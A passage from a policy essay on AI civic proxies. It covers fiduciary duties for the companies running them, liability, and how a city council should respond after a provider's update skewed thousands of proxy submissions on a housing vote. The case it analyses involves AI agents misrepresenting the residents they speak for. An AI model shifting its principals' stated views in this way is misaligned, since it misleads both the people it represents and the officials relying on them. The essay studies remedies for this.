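Stanford's AI institute, HAI, would go further by making both the company that runs an agent and the company that trained its model fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. This is hard to apply when the same model speaks for the nurse and for everyone who disagrees with her. The developer could promise not to favour either side, but that would not meet a fiduciary's duty of loyalty.

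Critics can fairly call the duty of loyalty vague. A loyal proxy might follow the nurse's stated wishes or move her points to the dangerous bus stop, depending on whether she wants a delegate or a trustee. Human fiduciaries work under a long line of court decisions, and lawyers can lose their licences. Nobody has comparable experience with software, and a 2 per cent bias across thousands of proxies would be hard to prove. Kapoor and colleagues concede that making an agent loyal is "far from solved", and that a company that starts out serving its users may change direction later.

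The other objection to a strict duty is its cost. If audits and insurance cost $100,000 a year, a provider with 50,000 users pays $2 per user, while one with 500 users pays $200 per user. A strict duty could drive out the volunteer groups and small firms that residents might trust most.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, suggest a way around part of this. They treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than applying it directly to software, and they find that computer science's current approach leaves out loyalty and conflicts of interest. For a civic proxy, the list could begin with rules an auditor can check: the provider takes no money from anyone with a stake in the decision, uses the memory file for nothing else, and publishes its instructions. These rules would miss subtle disloyalty, but they are specific and not very expensive.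 A general duty could then cover schemes that nobody thought to list.

### Liability and political accountability

A lawsuit can determine who pays without revealing why the proxies began opposing the flats, because companies often settle without admitting anything. Residents can demand an explanation from a councillor who relied on the distorted submissions, and vote her out, even if she broke no law.

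Voters themselves owe no such explanation, so nobody can make the nurse justify a secret vote. John Stuart Mill wanted most voting to be public because a vote affects other people. Modern democracies keep votes secret, despite the loss of scrutiny, because open voting exposes people to bribes and threats. Representatives generally vote in public because the people they represent need to know how they used their power.

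An AI proxy resembles a voter in its relationship to the city and a representative in its relationship to the nurse it acts for. It carries only her opinion, so neighbours who could force it to explain itself would in effect be interrogating her. She is entitled to ask it anything. A proxy that bargains is closer to a representative for both the city and the nurse. Other participants give things up in response to its arguments, so they can fairly expect it to offer reasons during the discussion, though not the ones she told it in confidence.

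The provider, Northside, is in a different position from its proxies. It influences 6,000 submissions though no resident elected it, rather like a party headquarters. It should have to explain its updates, tests and instructions in public, which it can do without revealing any resident's views. A council committee could summon its managers, and should be able to exclude the company if they refuse to come.

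### What the public body should do

The council voted on the flats before anyone understood the update. It now owes something to residents on both sides, and how much depends on whether the error could have changed its decision.

It should disclose the problem in every case, even before it has all the facts. The notice should name the provider and say how many submissions were affected, in which direction they moved, and whether the council relied on them. It does not need to name any residents.

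The city may then have to discount the submissions. It should set aside every revision that followed the update, whichever side it favoured, because discarding only the ones officials dislike would add another distortion. But deleting all the proxies' submissions would silence 6,000 people, so the city should use the versions from before the update while it asks those residents what they want. Officials should also consider the arguments in the submissions they discount. In American federal rulemaking, comments are not votes, and an agency has to respond to significant points. If a proxy warned that the flats would flood a street, the city should still check the drains.

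Reopening a decision is justified when the error may have affected it and the council can still change it. American courts similarly ask whether a federal agency's mistake did any harm. The case for reopening is very clear here because the council rejected the rule by one vote and cited public opposition. It should suspend its decision, let the affected residents confirm or correct their views, give everyone else time to respond, and vote again. If it had rejected the rule only because of the drains, correcting the record might be enough.

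Officials may have to repeat a binding secret vote because they cannot tell which ballots were wrong. Suppose residents had voted on the flats directly, the rule had lost by 900 votes, and the update had switched 1,500 proxies from yes to no. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the update moved it by 3,000 and reversed the result. If the rule had lost by 5,000, the result could stand, because the rule would have lost even without the update.

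Repeating a vote can favor one side, because different people turn out the second time and the richer campaign can better afford another round. If every fault led to a repeat, the losing side would also have a reason to sabotage a proxy. The city should therefore set the threshold for a repeat before the first vote and let an independent body apply it. Northside should pay for the repeat, and its users should get enough notice to vote for themselves.
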